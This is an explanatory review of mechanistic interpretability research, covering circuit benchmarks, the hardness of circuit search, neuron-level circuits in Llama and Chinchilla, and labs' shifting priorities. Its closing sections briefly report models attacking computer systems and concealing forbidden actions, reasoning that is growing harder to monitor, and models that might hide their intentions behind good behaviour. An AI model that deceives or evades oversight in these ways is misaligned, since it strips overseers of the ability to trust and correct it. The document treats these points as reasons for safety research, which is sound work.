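A benchmark can reduce selection effects by fixing the tasks in advance. Mueller and colleagues included the name task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They added two others because researchers had paid them little attention: multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions with "Easy" and "Challenge" parts.

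They scored each search method by how closely its circuits matched the full model, using circuits that contained between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections:

distance = average over circuit sizes of |1 − faithfulness|

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 on this scale, so a lower distance is better. These are the best results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Best distance | Distance of random circuits |
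| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right name | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 96% on addition, 88% on subtraction | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Colours of objects | 92% | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| ARC Easy | 93% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| ARC Challenge | 79% | 0.18 | 0.74 |

In Llama, the methods did best on the two familiar tasks and worst on the difficult science questions. Accuracy doesn't explain this order, because Llama was less accurate on names than on ARC Easy. The order was different in Gemma-2 2B, where the best distance on ARC Easy (0.04) was close to that on names (0.03) and slightly better than that on colours (0.06).

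These scores concern only level one, and a low distance doesn't guarantee a circuit small enough to understand. If a method's circuits failed completely below 1% of the connections and worked perfectly above that, its distance would still be only about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is more than 300 connections, and in larger models it is many more.

The choice of method also affects which components researchers find. Li and Subramani compared two automated methods and found that their circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. One method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

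Methods are still improving, so some of the differences between tasks may shrink. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well on the benchmark.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is in principle to search for circuits. One version of the problem is to find a set of at most u neurons that reproduces an MLP's output on a single input. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets, which is too many to try them all.

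Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that is probably even harder. They think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits can look faithful on test prompts and then fail elsewhere. Limiting the network to a few layers doesn't remove the difficulty, nor do the standard kinds of approximation they examined.

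They also identified an easier problem, finding a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. If neurons are removed one by one from the top of a list, the network gives the right output at first but not once all are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. A search can find such a point by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The neurons left just before that point form a working circuit, but many of them may be unnecessary.

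Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this easier problem but unlikely to solve the harder ones. This would explain why ACDC can give interesting results and still return circuits with unnecessary parts.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows why testing parts one at a time can miss superfluous ones. If two parts cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, so both look essential even though removing both leaves the output unchanged.

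Hadad and colleagues also used verification software to find circuits in image classifiers and prove that each circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a small region around a given image. Tiny changes to the image could make circuits found by ordinary sampling disagree with the network. The proofs are similar in rigour to level four, but they show only which parts of the network are sufficient, not what those parts do.

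The hardness results describe the worst possible networks, and trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider the evidence for this discouraging so far, but the network trained on modular addition did have such regularities. Waves at five frequencies described most of what its 512 neurons did, so Nanda's group didn't have to search through subsets of them.

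## Whether these features carry over to complex capabilities

When a user asks a language model for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in order, the task has almost none of the features that made the explained behaviours convenient to study.

When a model is asked for a program that removes duplicates, many different answers would be correct. It could name a variable `seen` or `found`, for example, so there is no single right token whose logit researchers can measure. Matched prompts are hard to write, because changing "removes duplicates" to "sorts" changes almost the whole answer. Researchers can easily guess an algorithm for removing duplicates, but the algorithm describes the program rather than how the network writes it. The network also runs once for each token, perhaps a hundred times in all, and each run draws on the text already written.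 A full explanation would therefore have to trace information from the network into the text and back. Explaining how a model writes a long argument raises the same problems, and people may also disagree about whether the argument is good.

Researchers could trace one token at a time, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme. But a hundred-token program would need a hundred attribution graphs, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. Mechanistic accounts of programming so far cover only fragments of the task, such as closing a string.

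### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of circuit analysis on a large model. It studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, a task that still needs only a one-token answer. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

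The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from biology to accounting. A model has to work out which answer is right and then produce its letter. The researchers studied only the second step, which a smaller model couldn't do. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The large model scored 68% with letters and 65% with the text.

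Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads. Because each component adds to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate every component's direct effect on the logits of the four answer letters from a single run per prompt. 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced these 45 components' activity with their activity on a question that had a different correct answer, the model mostly switched to that question's letter.

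The letter comes before the text of its answer, and a transformer attends only to earlier tokens. The vector at "B" therefore can't show whether the text after it is right. Chinchilla seems to solve this in two steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer and bring back information about it.
2. "Correct letter" heads use that information in their queries. They attend to the matching letter and raise its logit.

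To find out how the second group matches an answer to a letter, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average and a remainder:

(average query + q) · (average key + k)

Only one of the four products in this expression, q · k, carried much information about which letter was right. The researchers could compress q and k to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In the head they plotted, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query points roughly towards the corner for the right answer.

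The heads apparently use both an item's place in the list and the identity of the familiar letters. If the corners stood only for "first item", "second item" and so on, the heads should work equally well with other labels. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

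Lieberum and colleagues could therefore use standard methods to locate the important parts of a very large model, but they only partly worked out what those parts represent. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched. Their study left out how Chinchilla determines the right answer, which is probably the harder part, given how little researchers could explain about the lookup of athletes' sports.

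### Smaller circuits made of neurons

Some of these difficulties may come from the units researchers use. A whole MLP layer can perform many functions at once, and a transcoder only approximates the original network. Sparse training gives cleaner units but needs far more computation. Arora and colleagues instead looked for circuits among the roughly 460,000 ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

Their main test was verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence on the logit difference as

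influence ≈ (activity on this sentence − activity on the matched sentence) × sensitivity of the logit difference to that neuron

For example, a neuron might have an activity of 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent". If each unit of activity raises the logit difference by 0.4, the neuron's estimated influence is 0.6. To calculate this sensitivity, the researchers replaced the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for that sentence. They then tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

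A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and roughly 100 neurons could control the model's choice. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which is about as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features.

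The method also worked without matched sentences, by comparing each neuron's activity with zero. That could help with behaviours for which nobody knows how to write a matching prompt. But the researchers still used matched pairs to score the circuits.

Even a small set of neurons can have far too many connections for a person to follow. For the simple task of choosing between two forms of a verb, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

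### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The same researchers then studied questions that need two facts. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it can use a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had found the intermediate "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a transcoder.

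In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an automatic search returned 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | What one of them responds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
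| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activity by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't depend on a separate representation of Texas.

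One of the "say a capital" neurons had a similar role in other questions. Changing that neuron's activity alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about different cities.

This is a level-two account of a short chain of reasoning. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and their method, like attribution graphs, holds attention patterns fixed when it assigns influence. The step from Dallas to Texas is a recalled fact, and the account doesn't show how the weights store it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

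### How many neurons have one meaning

Neurons are useful units only if people can tell what they respond to. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that people can do this for most neurons in modern models. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped write some of the early papers that presented neurons as tangled.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, his team counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". The team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

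Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and thinks it detects a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In his view, neurons group related things and the groups branch out during training, so superposition was the wrong explanation. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

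The 90% figure isn't directly comparable to the roughly 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged interpretable in 2023, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, with different tools. A newer result on GPT-2 XL allows a closer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

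A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says the share depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activity, among other choices, and warns against relying on a single score. One neuron is strongly active for the *Titanic* and weakly active for voyages in general and steam engines, which could count as one meaning with related offshoots or as several meanings.

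Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that some of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His other objection would apply even if the 90% figure were right. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and researchers couldn't tell this from either neuron's label.

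### From labels to computations

This gap occurs in arithmetic. Llama's addition neurons perform modular addition only as groups, so correctly labeling each neuron would not have revealed the modular addition.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, goes beyond labels by examining what neurons do within circuits. It concludes that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at a time, and that people can describe them concisely and predict their activity. For sparsity, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 raised the loss by only 2.9%. (This model uses a selection of its MLP blocks for each token, and the 4,096 are the neurons in the selected blocks.)

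This small share is still many neurons, since a 40-layer model that needs 320 per layer uses 12,800 to predict one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% of neurons in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold. As models get larger, their neurons may therefore become easier to describe while their predictions become harder to explain in full. The test is strict because it preserves nearly all of the model's predictive ability. Explaining one choice, such as "are" over "is", takes far fewer neurons.

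The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of Goodfire's work but points out that researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer language models to explain unexpected behaviour and to anticipate problems before anyone saw them in use. A description can predict a neuron's activity well on ordinary text and still fail in the unusual situations that worry people most. Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads are a mild example, since the obvious description worked for A, B, C and D but only partly for other letters.

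### Explanations produced by AI agents

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could study thousands of them for each token by hand. Gao and colleagues needed about a researcher-day for each of three tiny circuits. Explaining a complex capability would probably take a lot of automated work, some of which current AI models can do.

Describing neurons is already largely automatic. Arora and colleagues took their descriptions of the neurons in the Dallas circuit from an earlier project, in which a language model proposed 20 descriptions of each neuron. A second model predicted the neuron's activity from each description, and the project kept the description that gave the best predictions. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write their descriptions. Arora and colleagues have also built ADAG, a pipeline that automatically traces and describes whole circuits.

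An agent can run many more experiments than a person, so it is well suited to work such as ablating neurons one by one or testing a rule on thousands of sentences. Turning a list of parts into an explanation is harder to automate. Someone still has to decide which of 257 neurons belong together, and whether a description is true or only fits the examples. An automatic label for one of Llama's last-digit neurons, for example, may fit the text it was based on but leave out the neuron's role in addition.

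It is also hard to tell how good an agent is. Testing it on a behaviour that people have already explained, and comparing its answer with theirs, may partly measure how well it recalls the literature. For example, the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name has been public since 2022, and many later papers describe it. A model trained on those papers could answer "name movers and S-inhibition heads" from memory. Even without remembering the details, it could guess that a copying task involves induction heads. An agent that scores well on such a test might do much worse on a behaviour that nobody has studied.

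The published answer can also be a poor standard. The 26-head circuit leaves out the MLPs, so a strict comparison would penalise an agent for correctly finding what the MLPs do. A more informative test would use a newly trained network or an unstudied behaviour, and score the agent on its predictions about new experiments. For example, an agent that understood line breaking should be able to predict which inserted characters will disrupt it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "@@".

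### Parts that serve several tasks

The amount of work also depends on how often models reuse the same parts, since explaining one task helps little with the next if the two share no parts. Several known parts have more than one use. Induction heads help GPT-2 small find a repeated name, Llama's addition neurons help answer questions about months, and its countdown heads seem to track the end of several kinds of text.

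Cammarata expects this kind of progress to build on itself, as in a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each solved part constrains the parts around it. He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, understanding a whole network could be easier than isolating a single broad concept such as deception.

The evidence for reuse is mixed. Li and Subramani found the same heads and MLP layers in many circuits, but these are large units that may do different things in each task. Shared neurons would be stronger evidence of reuse, yet circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads didn't even transfer from lettered to numbered answers.

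A catalogue of reusable parts would also not explain how a model combines them. Someone who knows every command in Python still has to read a program to find out what it does. In a language model, the combination can change with each prompt, so researchers may have to work out again how the parts interact, even when they recognise all of them.

### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

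Two laboratories that produced many of the accounts described here have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to work directly on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well, choosing those where its skills give it an advantage and measuring progress with empirical feedback.

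The last point addresses a weakness of circuit research, which is that researchers can refine an explanation for years without learning whether it is useful for anything else. If the goal is to detect a particular kind of bad behaviour, they can compare an interpretability method with simpler ones and drop it if it does no better.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce.

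The other reasons concern what newer models do. Developers often check a model by reading its output and its written reasoning, but this works less well if the model can solve problems without writing the steps down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents need to know what drove the model's decisions.

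These uses don't always require an end-to-end explanation. An investigator may only need to know whether a model internally represented an action as forbidden, not how its weights produced that representation. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

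### The case for continuing

The main argument for ambitious reverse-engineering is that partial methods can miss details that matter for safety. Cammarata argues that deceptive behaviour is probably built from smaller parts, and that researchers who look only for "deception" may overlook these parts and their details. Nanda's example of the pointed-object and sock neurons supports this argument as well as his own. If ordinary neurons can become dangerous in combination, a monitor for one suspicious concept could miss the danger, and researchers would need to understand how the neurons work together.

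Lieberum and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying Chinchilla. A model might behave well to hide its intentions, so good behaviour alone cannot rule out hidden intentions. Detailed knowledge of the model's reasoning could help expose them.

These arguments show why a full explanation would be valuable, but not that researchers can get one in time. Cammarata is also optimistic that they can, but he calls his essay a working hypothesis. He describes the idea that studying neurons and circuits directly might be most of what the field needs as highly speculative. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important update about how models work, but not evidence that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

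Work on each approach can also help the other. Better neuron descriptions could improve a monitor long before researchers can fully explain how a model programs, and investigating a real incident could show which mechanisms are worth tracing further. The main tradeoff is researchers' time, and how to divide it depends on how soon full explanations would be available.
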